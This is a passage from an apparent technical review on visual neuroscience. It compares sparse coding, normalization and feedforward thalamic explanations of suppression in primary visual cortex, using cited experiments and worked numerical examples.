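The case against synaptic depression is stronger. In brain tissue studied outside the body, synapses take 60 to 600 milliseconds to recover from depression, but the macaque neurons began to recover from a mask no more than 20 milliseconds after the normal delay for a response.

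The timing of suppression is also hard to explain with the LCA. A unit that was silent before the mask appeared must cross its threshold before it can inhibit others. Suppression should therefore begin later than an ordinary response, unless the preferred grating had already brought that unit close to threshold.

### Silencing the cortex

Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld (2022), in *Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1*, tested the role of the cortex more directly. They used light to activate inhibitory neurons in mouse V1, which silenced the excitatory neurons, and measured the current that layer 4 cells still received from the thalamus. They scored the effect of a mask as

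masking index = (P − (T + M)) / (P + (T + M))

where P, T and M are the responses to the plaid, the test grating alone and the mask alone. The index is negative if the plaid evokes less than the sum of the separate responses, and positive if it evokes more.

In 16 cells, the average index was −0.22 with the cortex active and −0.23 with it silenced. In 11 of the 12 cells where the mask had a clear effect, it changed the response in the same direction under both conditions. The input from the thalamus therefore already contains the effect of the mask. Because these recordings measured excitatory current, they don't directly show whether cortical inhibition adds suppression. But in a separate set of recordings, the index for the membrane potential, which also reflects inhibition, was similar at −0.20.

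Adaptation gave a less clear result in mice than in cats. After the mice adapted to the mask, neurons that preferred the mask barely responded to it. Among neurons that preferred the test grating and had shown suppression, the average index changed from −0.61 to −0.37. Much of the suppression remained, but the change is consistent with a cortical contribution. Barbera and colleagues caution that long exposure to a grating may also have less specific effects on the cortex and thalamus.

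Many mouse neurons respond more strongly to a plaid than to either of its gratings alone, and the same feedforward model can explain this. A sharply tuned simple cell sums input from relay cells covering many parts of the plaid, so places where the gratings reinforce each other and places where they cancel average out. A weakly tuned cell may receive most of its input from only one of these two kinds of place. In the two-cell example, a neuron with several inputs like cell A and none like cell B would respond more strongly to the plaid.

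The model predicts that shifting the mask sideways by part of a stripe will turn facilitation into suppression in weakly tuned cells. Such shifts significantly changed the responses of 57 percent of 814 imaged neurons, and individual neurons often switched between facilitation and suppression. The shifts also changed response size in 14 of 15 LGN cells. Averaged over all mask positions, LGN responses to the plaid were still reduced to 79 percent of those to the test grating alone.

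Another prediction, that weakly tuned neurons should be the most sensitive to the mask's position, had less support. Firing rates showed no clear relationship between tuning and sensitivity to position, and membrane potentials only partly matched the prediction. Barbera and colleagues attribute this to differences in spike threshold and to having tested most neurons with only four mask positions. Simulations with these limitations produced a similar scatter, which makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm the prediction.

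There is also a cortical explanation for facilitation. *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex* found that facilitation dominated responses to plaids in mice, and attributed it to recurrent connections among cortical neurons. Barbera and colleagues think studies disagree about how common facilitation is because some did not align the test grating with each neuron's preferred orientation. When they rotated both gratings by 45 degrees, the average index in their imaging data rose from −0.44 to −0.15. This could explain the disagreement, but it does not rule out recurrent connections as another cause of facilitation.

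### Contrast invariance without competition

Priebe and Ferster also argue that input from the LGN and a spike threshold can explain orientation tuning. A simple cell's membrane potential is about as broadly tuned as a linear model predicts from its receptive field map. Its firing is up to three times more narrowly tuned than predicted, so the narrowing happens at the threshold. When experimenters cooled the cortex or silenced it with electrical stimulation, the remaining input had orientation tuning similar to the intact cell's.

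A threshold alone should make tuning broaden with contrast, which is called the iceberg effect. The LGN input adds a second problem, because part of it depends on orientation, part does not, and both parts grow with contrast (Cimenser and Miller, 2014, *The Effects of Short-Term Synaptic Depression at Thalamocortical Synapses on Orientation Tuning*). Unless something suppresses the untuned part, a high-contrast grating at the wrong orientation could make the cell fire.

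Saturation in the LGN can help keep a simple cell from responding to a horizontal grating. In the two-cell example, a horizontal grating at 60 percent contrast would, without saturation, raise the summed input to 40 spikes per second, above the threshold of 25. With saturation, the input peaks at 22, so the simple cell stays silent.

Another candidate is push-pull inhibition. *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression* describes its wiring. ON-center relay cells fire more when the center of their receptive field is light, and OFF-center cells fire more when it is dark. In the "on" region of a simple cell's field, ON-center cells excite the simple cell directly, while OFF-center cells inhibit it through an intermediate cortical neuron. A grating at the preferred orientation drives excitation and inhibition in turn. A perpendicular grating drives both at once, so they largely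 cancel.

Recordings inside cat neurons support this arrangement. *Synaptic integration in striate cortical simple cells* found that the "pull" came mainly from active inhibition within the cortex, and that strong inhibition could double or triple a cell's membrane conductance.

In sparse coding, the feedforward drive φᵢ · x includes negative weights, but relay cells can only excite their targets. Push-pull inhibition is a way to build those negative weights. Although it involves cortical neurons, it is not competition between features, so evidence for it is compatible with both sparse coding and its rivals.

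David Ferster's group also gives noise a role. In a thesis from that group, *Mechanisms Underlying Response Suppression in Cat Visual Cortex*, Finn (2007) used recordings inside neurons to test whether contrast invariance needs inhibition, and argued that excitatory feedforward input can explain the invariance.

Noise can keep the width of a cell's orientation tuning nearly constant across contrasts. Suppose a cell's average depolarization follows a bell curve over orientation with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. It peaks at 8 millivolts for a low-contrast grating and 16 for a high-contrast one, and the spike threshold is 6 millivolts above rest. Without noise, the half-width of the firing curve grows from 10.3 degrees at low contrast to 17.3 at high contrast. With noise that has a standard deviation of 4 millivolts, the half-widths are 17.0 and 17.8 degrees.

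Fluctuations in the membrane potential sometimes carry it over the spike threshold even when its average is below the threshold, which broadens the tuning for faint gratings. The fluctuations matter less at high contrast. Contrast-invariant tuning is therefore weak evidence for sparse coding over a feedforward model.

### Whether the LGN could carry out sparse inference

One can reply to this evidence using Zhu and Rozell's distinction between a computation and the circuit that performs it. If sparse coding describes only what the visual system computes, part of the computation could take place in the LGN. Barbera and colleagues similarly suggest that the feedforward circuit might implement the general rules of normalization.

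The reply works better for normalization than for sparse inference, because normalization only needs a measure of overall contrast. In sparse inference, a mask suppresses a unit only if the dictionary contains suitable competitors, such as the plaid element. A relay cell responds to light in one small region, and its saturation does not depend on whether V1 has a neuron for the plaid. Fast masks also separate the two accounts, because suppression remains strong even when V1 neurons barely respond to the mask and so can't explain away much of the image.

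Feedback could in principle give the LGN access to the dictionary if LGN cells acted as error neurons, comparing the image with a reconstruction from V1. A masked neuron would then lose excitation, as Priebe and Ferster observed. But in mice, the mask still had its effect when V1 was silenced and could not send a reconstruction. Barbera and colleagues note that silencing may not have removed all feedback from higher areas, so the experiment does not rule out this version of the reply, but it leaves it with little support.

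More plausibly, the LGN limits contrast and V1 then computes a sparse code from the LGN's output. Adding saturating relay cells might correct the largest mismatch in Zhu and Rozell's simulations, where masks suppressed responses too weakly. However, cross-orientation suppression would then be weaker evidence about whether V1 uses a sparse code.

The feedforward model also weakens the argument from variety. Differences in how a mask affects neurons can come from the arrangement of their LGN inputs rather than from different competitors. Still, it's less obvious how relay cells without orientation preferences would produce the specific suppressive features that *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* found in macaques. Stimulating single cortical neurons is a more direct way to look for competition because it bypasses the LGN.

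### Surround suppression

Little of this evidence applies to surround suppression, which Freeman and colleagues exclude from their account. A surround can lie entirely outside the region that supplies a neuron's main LGN input, in which case it would not depress those synapses. Surround suppression also depends on orientation, and it occurs even when the center is shown to one eye and the surround to the other. LGN relay cells respond to only one eye, so they cannot easily explain suppression between the eyes.

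A mask in the other eye sometimes suppresses a neuron as well. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to a separate cortical process related to binocular rivalry, in which perception alternates between different images shown to the two eyes. This suppression can take hundreds of milliseconds to reach full strength. Ordinary cross-orientation suppression is much faster and is strongest when both gratings reach the same eye.

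The LGN may still contribute to surround suppression, since its cells also have suppressive surrounds. Smith and colleagues reduced this contribution by switching the surround between perpendicular and parallel stripes, which should affect LGN cells that aren't tuned to orientation about equally. The later onset they measured therefore applies mainly to the part of surround suppression that depends on orientation.

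Other recordings also point to more than one mechanism. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* (Henry, Jazayeri and colleagues, 2020) separated the surround's influence into untuned suppression, tuned suppression and tuned facilitation, each with its own timing and spatial extent. *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied responses to gratings of different orientations in awake monkeys. Fast suppression was strongest in the layers that receive input from the LGN, while slow suppression was three times stronger in the output layers.

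Evidence that surround suppression arises in the cortex does not show that competition between overlapping features causes it. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* reviews two main possible causes, inhibition within V1 and reduced excitation, which could come from the thalamus or higher areas. Sparse coding can describe either kind of circuit, but for the tuned part of the suppression it predicts that neurons representing the surround should suppress a neuron more strongly the more their features overlap with its own.

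## Whether cortical neurons with overlapping features suppress each other

The most direct test of competition between cortical neurons is to make one fire, bypassing the LGN, and measure which of its neighbors fire less.

### What each account predicts

Under the sparse inference formula for two active units, extra drive to one unit raises its response and lowers the other's by g times that increase, where g is the overlap of their elements. Ten extra spikes in one neuron would reduce the other's response by five spikes if the overlap is 0.5, and by one if it is 0.1. If the overlap is negative, the other's response rises instead. Other active units add indirect effects such as disinhibition, so a single pair may not follow this rule, but across many pairs suppression should grow with overlap.

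Divisive normalization with a broad pool does not predict more suppression between neurons with similar features. If the extra spikes count toward the pool, they reduce every neuron's response by the same fraction. Neurons that the current image drives strongly therefore lose more spikes, so an experimenter has to average over images of many orientations. A pool weighted toward similar features, like the one Burg and colleagues fitted to macaque recordings, does predict more suppression between similar neurons, as does sparse inference.

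A third possibility is that neurons mainly excite others with similar tuning, which physiologists call like-to-like excitation. If so, the neurons with the most similar tuning would gain the most spikes, or at least lose the fewest.

### Stimulating one neuron

Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, ran this test in awake mice. They gave some excitatory neurons in layer 2/3 a light-sensitive protein so that a focused laser could make one chosen neuron fire, and they tracked its neighbors' activity with a fluorescent calcium sensor. They timed each stimulation to the start of a faint drifting grating. In separate recordings from anesthetized animals that saw no grating, the same kind of stimulation added about six spikes in a quarter of a second. On control trials, they aimed the laser at spots without a light-sensitive cell.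 They excluded neighbors within 25 micrometers of the target because the laser might have excited them directly.

The effect on any one neighbor was tiny. Chettih and Harvey repeated each stimulation 150 to 200 times and estimated that a reliable measurement of a single pair would take about 2,500 repeats. They therefore based their conclusions on averages over 153,689 pairs involving 518 stimulated neurons.

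On average, a stimulated neuron suppressed the others. It tended to excite neurons less than 70 micrometers away, most strongly suppressed those about 110 micrometers away, and had no net effect beyond 300 micrometers.

Chettih and Harvey measured similarity by signal correlation, the correlation between two neurons' expected responses to gratings of varied direction, stripe width and drift rate. Suppression increased with signal correlation after they accounted for distance and for the two neurons' shared trial-to-trial fluctuations. The trend was about the same at all distances.

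The population's response showed the same selectivity. When the grating matched the stimulated neuron's preferred orientation, stimulation weakened the activity pattern that signals that orientation by about 2 percent. Stimulating neurons with other preferences had no such effect. A broad pool would have weakened the response to every orientation equally, and like-to-like excitation would have strengthened the response to the matching one.

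These results favor sparse inference or a tuned normalization pool, but three details fit sparse inference poorly:

- Suppression did not depend on whether two neurons preferred the same stripe width, although elements with different stripe widths overlap less.
- The pairs whose activity was most strongly correlated excited each other. In sparse inference, near-duplicates should compete the hardest.
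- Suppression was strongest between the most strongly anticorrelated neurons. If their elements have a negative overlap, they should excite each other.

The last two comparisons measure overlap only roughly, because they use the correlation of activity over a whole recording, which also reflects influences such as running. Chettih and Harvey suggest that the competitors may be small pools of nearly identical neurons that excite one another. A sparse coding unit would then correspond to a pool, and the second objection would no longer apply.

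Chettih and Harvey also built a simple network to show what such competition could do. Its input was the sum of two gratings, at 60 and 120 degrees, which drove many neurons tuned to orientations in between. With competition between similar neurons, the network's response was close to the sum of its responses to each grating alone. With equally strong but untuned inhibition, its response was a thresholded copy of the blurred input. The competition explained away the intermediate orientations, but they chose the network's connections to produce this effect.

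Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite average effect in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*. They stimulated 54 single neurons in V1 while mice rested. About 15 percent of the other neurons fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1 percent fired less. The neurons that fired more had been more strongly correlated with the stimulated neuron beforehand.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each method can detect. Neurons in a resting mouse fire so rarely that a further drop is hard to see, so Ribeiro and colleagues think they heavily undercounted suppressed neurons. That undercount doesn't explain why they found so much excitation. Their result challenges the claim that single neurons mostly suppress others, but it doesn't directly test whether suppression depends on shared features, because they did not sort neurons by visual tuning.

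### Stimulating groups of neurons

In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) used light to stimulate groups of about ten neurons while mice viewed a gray screen. Across 160 groups, the average activity of the remaining neurons fell, with about 5.6 percent significantly less active and 2.3 percent significantly more active. The average suppression depended on the total number of added spikes. Roughly 100 light pulses had a similar average effect whether the team divided them among 3, 10 or 33 neurons.

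The effect again depended on distance. Neurons within 30 micrometers of a stimulated cell became more active, while those 50 to 150 micrometers away became less active. When all the neurons in a stimulated group preferred similar orientations, nearby neurons with the same preference became more active and nearby neurons with the perpendicular preference became less active, which is the opposite of feature competition. Farther away, the groups suppressed neurons of every preference.

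Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, stimulated more than 1,000 groups of 1 to 100 neurons that preferred the same orientation, again while the animals viewed a gray screen. To interpret the effects, they trained a decoder to read orientation from the neurons' responses to real gratings, then applied it to the unstimulated neurons' activity.

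Stimulating one or two neurons made the decoder less likely to output their preferred orientation, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely to. The result for small groups agrees with Chettih and Harvey's, but it appears only in the pattern of activity across the population. On average, stimulating small groups affected neurons with the same preferred orientation about as much as those with the perpendicular one.

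The LCA does not predict this reversal. While the set of active units stays the same, the effects of stimulated units add up, so ten units that overlap a neighbor should suppress it ten times as much as one does, until it stops responding. A gray screen is a poor test of this prediction because, without an image as input, an LCA has no other active units to suppress. Still, competition alone can't explain why stimulating a large group makes activity in the rest of the population resemble its response to the group's preferred orientation.

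*Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* found that stimulating neurons that preferred the same sound frequency selectively weakened the responses of other neurons with that preference. A model that suppressed all the unstimulated neurons, or a random subset of them, did not reproduce the data.

Feedback between visual areas may also depend on overlap. The review *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* describes an experiment in which Fişek and colleagues stimulated neurons in LM, a higher visual area of the mouse. V1 neurons whose receptive fields overlapped those of the stimulated neurons became less active, while V1 neurons with slightly offset fields became more active. Overlap here refers only to the positions of the receptive fields, not to the patterns the neurons respond to.

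The V1 experiments all used mice, whereas most recordings of end-stopping and surround suppression come from cats and monkeys. Unlike cats and monkeys, mice do not have orientation columns, the patches of cortex in which neighboring neurons share a preferred orientation. In a cat or monkey, a neuron's nearest neighbors also have similar tuning, so the effects of distance and tuning would be harder to separate.

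### Excitatory wiring and inhibitory results

Anatomical evidence seems to support like-to-like excitation. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) combined activity recordings with electron microscope images of the same tissue from one mouse. They traced connections from 148 neurons to 4,811 others. They compared connected pairs with pairs whose axon and dendrite came within 5 micrometers of each other without forming a synapse.

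Connected neurons responded more similarly to natural movies than these unconnected pairs, and connected pairs with more similar responses had larger synapses. Ding and colleagues then used a neural network model of the recorded neurons to separate what each neuron responded to from where its receptive field lay. Only feature similarity predicted synapses beyond what the paths of the axons and dendrites could explain. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* confirmed the rule for 706 connected pairs by comparing the images that best drive each neuron, but it used the same dataset, so it is not an independent replication.

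A synapse is only one of the routes by which a neuron can influence another. An excitatory neuron also excites inhibitory interneurons, and these inhibit other excitatory neurons. Stimulation measures the sum of all the routes. An invented example with three kinds of pair shows how the sum can reverse the trend in the wiring:

| Pair of neurons | Direct excitation | Net effect with broad inhibition of 3 | Tuned inhibition | Net effect with tuned inhibition |
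|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 0 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately similar | 1 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Nearly identical | 6 | +3 | 4 | +2 |

Direct excitation grows with similarity in every row. With broad inhibition, neurons suppress dissimilar neurons most. With tuned inhibition, moderately similar neurons suppress each other more than dissimilar ones do, and only neurons with nearly identical features excite each other. Chettih and Harvey found that most pairs followed the pattern for tuned inhibition, and that the most similar neurons did excite each other.

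Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, derived the conditions for this reversal. In their smallest model, two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population influence one another. Let J be the strength of a connection between excitatory populations, and α the strength of excitation onto the inhibitory population relative to J. If inhibitory connections are twice as strong as J, stimulating one excitatory population changes the other by

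(J + 2J²(1 − α)) / (1 + 4J²(α − 1))

With J = 0.5 and α = 1, the effect is +0.5, the same as the direct connection. With α = 3, it is about −0.17, even though the direct connection is still excitatory. Stronger inhibitory synapses can shrink the effect, but they can't make it negative unless the inhibitory neurons also receive strong enough excitation.

Sadeh and Clopath then simulated hundreds of neurons with realistic receptive fields. Similar neurons suppressed each other more only if the connections to and from inhibitory neurons also favored similar fields, and even then the most similar excitatory neurons excited each other. Oldenburg and colleagues also concluded from their own data that the connections to and from inhibitory neurons must be tuned. Their model failed to reproduce the suppression of similar neurons beyond 50 micrometers when only its excitatory connections were tuned.

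Ogando and colleagues found a type of interneuron with the required connections. They stimulated excitatory neurons, which strongly activated interneurons that contain the protein somatostatin, especially those with the same orientation preference. When they stimulated about ten of these interneurons that shared a preference, excitatory neurons with that preference were suppressed the most. *Feature-tuned synaptic inputs to somatostatin interneurons drive context-dependent processing* also found that these interneurons receive input from similarly tuned excitatory neurons, and linked the circuit to the effects of visual context in V1.

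The circuit can also account for the effect of group size. In Ogando and colleagues' model, excitation between neurons starts out weak but grows faster than inhibition as more neurons become active. Inhibition dominates when one or two neurons fire, and excitation dominates when 25 do. Ogando and colleagues chose the connection strengths to produce this switch, so the model shows that the switch is possible but doesn't predict how many active neurons it should take.

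A further experiment tested for explaining away in mice viewing gratings. Stimulating somatostatin interneurons that preferred the displayed orientation reduced the decoder's average error by about 27 percent. It weakened the evidence for orientations 45 degrees away and preserved the evidence for the correct one. Stimulating interneurons with other preferences did not significantly improve decoding. Competition between explanations should have these effects, but the laser strengthened the inhibition artificially, and the experiment does not show how much of it occurs in normal vision.

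Tuned inhibition therefore makes the wiring compatible with competition, but it doesn't show that sparseness is the reason for the wiring. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025) trained the same recurrent network for different goals and compared its connections with those in mouse V1. Its connection patterns had an average correlation of 0.68 with the mouse data when it was trained to predict the next movie frame, but only 0.25 when it was trained to reproduce the current frame with little activity. The network learned its recurrent connections freely, whereas the LCA derives them from the overlap between features, so the result is stronger evidence against sparseness as a general training goal than against the LCA.

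### Surrounds that continue the pattern

Natural images provide a different test, because the features of an object tend to continue beyond any one neuron's receptive field. In *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex* (2026), Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons to natural images. For each neuron, they took the central pattern that drove it best and used the network to design the surrounds that would most strengthen or most weaken its response. When they showed these images to mice, the neurons responded as predicted.

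Surrounds that strengthened the response looked like natural continuations of the central pattern, while those that suppressed it differed from what one would expect in natural images. Fu and colleagues found similar principles in macaque V1.

Simple explaining away predicts that a continuing edge will weaken the central unit's response, because the edge activates overlapping units that take over part of that unit's share of the image. The sparsity penalty treats units as independent, so activity in a neighboring unit never makes the central unit's feature more probable. Disinhibition could strengthen some responses, but there is no reason for it to favor natural continuations.

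The result also seems to conflict with the classical finding that parallel stripes in the surround suppress a neuron the most, since parallel stripes continue the central grating. Yet Fu and colleagues' networks also accurately predicted responses to gratings. The results may differ because a ring of grating adds stripes on every side, while a natural contour usually continues only past its ends. In *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023) found that surrounds similar to the center suppressed units in deep neural networks, which is another reason for caution about a single rule. Because they studied artificial networks, this is weaker evidence about V1 than Fu and colleagues' recordings.

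Sparse coding can allow units to strengthen each other if its prior, the assumption about which coefficients are likely, reflects that some features tend to occur together. Yun and colleagues do this by adding a pairwise term to the cost function. The term lowers the effective overlap of two units from g to g − m, where m is large if their features often occur together. The units strengthen each other when m is greater than g.

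Suppose the overlap is 0.2, λ is 0.1 and the image drives the central unit at 1. If only that unit is driven, it responds at 0.90. If a continuing edge also drives a neighboring unit at 1, competition lowers the central unit's response to 0.75. With m = 0.4, the same edge instead raises the response to about 1.13.

A second layer can provide a similar prior. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities*, add a penalty for the difference between each first-layer coefficient and the value p that the second layer predicts for it. For one unit without competitors, the best coefficient becomes

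a = (b + kp − λ) / (1 + k)

or zero where that is negative, where b is the feedforward drive and k is the strength of the feedback. With a drive of 0.5, λ = 0.1 and k = 1, the response is 0.40 without feedback. It rises to 0.70 if the second layer predicts 1, and falls to 0.20 if it predicts 0. A surround that continues an edge raises p, and a surround that contradicts the edge lowers it. After training on natural images, feedback in Boutin and colleagues' network favored smooth continuations of contours and activated more first-layer units.

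Fu and colleagues explain their results in similar terms. In their Bayesian model, a neuron's activity reflects how probable its preferred central feature is, given which centers and surrounds tend to occur together. Their findings therefore count against sparse coding with independent units more than against inference in general. But the added prior makes the theory harder to test with surrounds alone, because it can explain both strengthening and suppression. Experimenters would have to fix the prior beforehand, using an independent estimate of which features occur together.

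### Separating overlap from similarity

The existing stimulation experiments compare neurons by their tuning to drifting gratings. This measure largely ignores phase, the position of the light and dark stripes within the receptive field, but overlap depends heavily on it. Two elements with the same position, orientation and stripe width have a strong positive overlap if their light regions coincide. The overlap is close to zero if one is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and strongly negative if one is light where the other is dark. In all three cases, neurons with these receptive fields can have the same average response to a drifting grating.

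An experimenter could map each neuron's light and dark regions, then stimulate one neuron at a time and compare three kinds of pair. The accounts predict different direct effects:

| Account | Same place and orientation, light regions coincide | Same place and orientation, light and dark reversed | Aligned end to end, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse inference, independent units | Suppression | Excitation | None |
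| Sparse inference, learned links | Suppression if overlap dominates | Excitation if overlap dominates | Excitation |
| Normalization, broad pool | Suppression | Equal suppression | Equal suppression |
| Normalization, tuned pool | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression |
| Like-to-like excitation alone | Excitation | Little or none | Excitation if responses are similar |

The reversed pairs are the best test for distinguishing sparse inference from tuned normalization, since Chettih and Harvey's main result is consistent with both. Swapping light and dark changes the sign of the suppression in sparse inference, but has no effect on it in Schwartz and Simoncelli's normalization model, because the pool squares each filter's output.

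The test needs simple cells, since complex cells respond similarly to both phases. The image must keep the second neuron moderately active, so that its firing can visibly rise or fall. Because the effect on one pair is so small, the experimenter would have to pool thousands of pairs of each kind. Repeating the test with clear and noisy images would show whether learned links gain influence as the image becomes less reliable.

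## Why a unit's measured response can differ from its dictionary element

The proposed test of competition starts from a map of each neuron's light and dark regions and assumes that the map shows the pattern the neuron represents. This assumption can fail under sparse inference, because "receptive field" may refer to three things: a unit's dictionary element, its effective filter (the direction in image space in which its response changes fastest, which depends on the image), and its measured field, which an experimenter gets by combining the unit's responses to many spots, gratings or noise images. All three have essentially the same shape for a linear-nonlinear neuron, but they can differ considerably for a unit that competes with others.

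### The effective filter

The equations for the best coefficients show where the difference comes from. Suppose an image activates a certain set of units. Let the columns of a matrix Φ be their dictionary elements, and let a be the list of their coefficients. While these units stay active, their equations together read

ΦᵀΦa = Φᵀx − λ1

where 1 is a list of ones. If no active element is a combination of the others, the solution is

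a = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀx − λ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹1

As with two units, each coefficient is a linear function of the image x plus a constant. The matrix that multiplies x is the pseudoinverse of Φ, and each unit's effective filter is its row of that matrix.

Multiplying the pseudoinverse by Φ gives the identity matrix, so a unit's effective filter has an inner product of 1 with its own element and 0 with every other active element. Adding a little of another active unit's element to the image therefore changes only that other unit's coefficient. In multiple regression, likewise, a predictor's coefficient depends only on the part of that predictor that the others can't reproduce.

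The angle between filter and element depends on how much of the element the other active elements can reproduce together, by adding or subtracting their patterns. If they can reproduce a share R of its power (the sum of its squared pixel values), then

cosine between filter and element = √(1 − R)

With a single competitor, R is the square of the overlap. An overlap of 0.5 tilts the filter by 30 degrees, and one of 0.9 tilts it by 64 degrees. Small overlaps also add up. Ten active units that each overlap the element by 0.2, but not one another, together reproduce 40 percent of its power and tilt the filter by 39 degrees.

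When a unit joins or leaves the active set, Φ gains or loses a column, and the effective filters of the other active units can change abruptly. A silent unit's effective filter is zero because small changes to the image don't bring it above its threshold.

### Several maps of one unit

The four-pixel dictionary from the end-stopping example has a short element, (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0), and a long one, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The table compares the short element with the maps that different procedures would give for its unit.

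| Map of the short unit | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary element | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Response to a single bright spot | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Effective filter, only the short unit active | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Effective filter, both units active | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Effective filter, only the long unit active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over strong white noise | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.09 |

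When both units are active, the short unit's filter has inhibitory ends that its element lacks, and its cosine with the element is 0.71. The long unit's filter changes just as much, becoming (1, 0, 0, 1), so the unit's response depends only on the two outer pixels, even though its element covers all four.

Small differences in the image can change these filters. Suppose the middle pixels have brightness 1 and the end pixels brighten from 0. Until the end pixels reach about 0.03, the long unit is silent and the end pixels have no effect on the short unit. After that, each increase of 0.1 in their brightness lowers the short unit's response by 0.14. At about 0.96, the short unit falls silent and its filter becomes zero.

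The last row of the table shows the result of the noise-averaging method that experimenters use on real cells. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, Stein's lemma implies that the average is proportional to the unit's average effective filter. When the noise is strong compared with λ, the short unit is active alone in a quarter of the images, active with the long unit in an eighth, and silent in the rest. The resulting map has inhibitory ends a third as strong as its center.

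The spots activate one unit at a time, while the noise often activates both units, so they give different maps of the same unit even when both procedures are done correctly. This is one way a real cell's measured field could depend on the experimenter's choice of stimuli.

Whatever the effective filter is at a given moment, the element is still the right pattern for reconstructing the image.

### Surfaces of equal response

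An iso-response surface is the set of all inputs that give a unit the same response. Its shape shows whether one fixed filter could explain the unit. A linear-nonlinear neuron has flat iso-response surfaces because changing the image in a direction perpendicular to the neuron's filter does not change the weighted sum. The output curve changes the response on each surface but not the surface's shape. In a two-dimensional slice through image space, the surfaces appear as straight, parallel contour lines.

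For a unit in a sparse code, each surface of constant response is flat while the set of active units stays the same and tilts wherever that set changes. With many units, the flat pieces can approximate a smooth curve. In the four-pixel example, the short unit has a response of 1.31 when the middle pixels have brightness 1 and the end pixels have brightness 0. If the end pixels brighten to 0.5, the middle pixels have to reach 1.47 to keep the response the same. The contour bends away from the origin because an image that matches the element less well needs more contrast to produce the same response.

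Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons* that curvature of this kind describes many of the known nonlinear effects, including end-stopping and gain control. Outward curvature makes a neuron more selective, while inward curvature makes it more tolerant, as when a complex cell responds to an edge at any of several positions. Overcomplete sparse codes produced outward curvature for both artificial data and natural scenes, but the standard form did not produce inward curvature, so it does not explain the tolerance of complex cells.

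Golden and colleagues consider the geometry a more fundamental explanation than separate purposes such as controlling gain or detecting the ends of lines. It does unify the effects, but it doesn't identify their cause, because divisive normalization also bends the surfaces outward. In the earlier normalization example, the vertical cell responds at half its maximum whenever

(vertical contrast)² = 0.04 + (horizontal contrast)²

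which describes a hyperbola that curves away from the origin.

The two accounts can still predict surfaces that bend differently. The hyperbola is symmetric because reversing the mask's light and dark stripes doesn't change its squared contrast. In a sparse code, a surface bends outward only where a suitable competitor becomes active. In the four-pixel dictionary, light ends bend the contour by activating the long unit, but dark ends activate nothing, so the contour stays straight. Measuring both sides of a neuron's contour would therefore be more informative than measuring only whether it curves.

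### Hyperselectivity

Vilankar and Field (2017), in *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, distinguish two properties often grouped under "selectivity". Classic selectivity refers to which stimulus drives a neuron best, while hyperselectivity refers to how steeply the response falls as the stimulus moves away from that optimum. A linear neuron's filter determines both, but the response of a neuron with curved iso-response surfaces can fall more steeply than its filter alone would produce.

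In the four-pixel example, the long element lies 45 degrees from the short one in image space. If λ is close to zero and an image that matches the short element turns 20 degrees toward the long one without changing its overall contrast, a linear filter's response falls by 6 percent, while the competing unit's falls by 40 percent. The filter and the unit still have the same best stimulus.

This distinction explains two results that look paradoxical. First, a neuron can be very narrowly tuned to a broadband stimulus, meaning that the stimulus contains many stripe widths at once but the neuron's response drops sharply when the stimulus changes slightly. Second, a neuron can appear to break the Gabor–Heisenberg limit. A linear filter that covers a small region must respond to a wide range of stripe widths, because a few stripes don't define a width precisely. This limit applies to linear filters,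 so competition between neurons can narrow the tuning further. An experimenter who assumed linearity would infer from such narrow tuning that the neuron's receptive field was larger than it is.

Vilankar and Field found that sparse coding produces this curvature and that the curvature grows as the dictionary becomes more overcomplete. They also showed that the curvature causes systematic errors when an experimenter estimates a neuron's optimal stimulus from spots or gratings. A linear neuron's responses to a complete set of perpendicular patterns, such as single pixels, determine its optimal stimulus. These responses are not enough for a competing unit, because its response to a combination of patterns is not the sum of its responses to each pattern.

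The strength of the penalty, λ, may also matter. In *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, Vilankar, Golden and Field trained a network with three elements in a plane. With λ at 0.001, the contours were almost straight and all three units responded to nearly every input. With λ at 0.25, the contours curved and only two units responded substantially at any point, which made the code much less redundant.

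A small λ alone doesn't explain the straight contours. With the penalty λΣa, a fully settled network needs at most two active units for a point in a plane, however small λ is, so the contours would still bend. The nearly linear result presumably reflects a different form of penalty, or a network that stopped before settling. Running time thus affects the shape of the iso-response surfaces, as it affects the amount of surround suppression in Zhu and Rozell's simulations.

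### Curvature across a population

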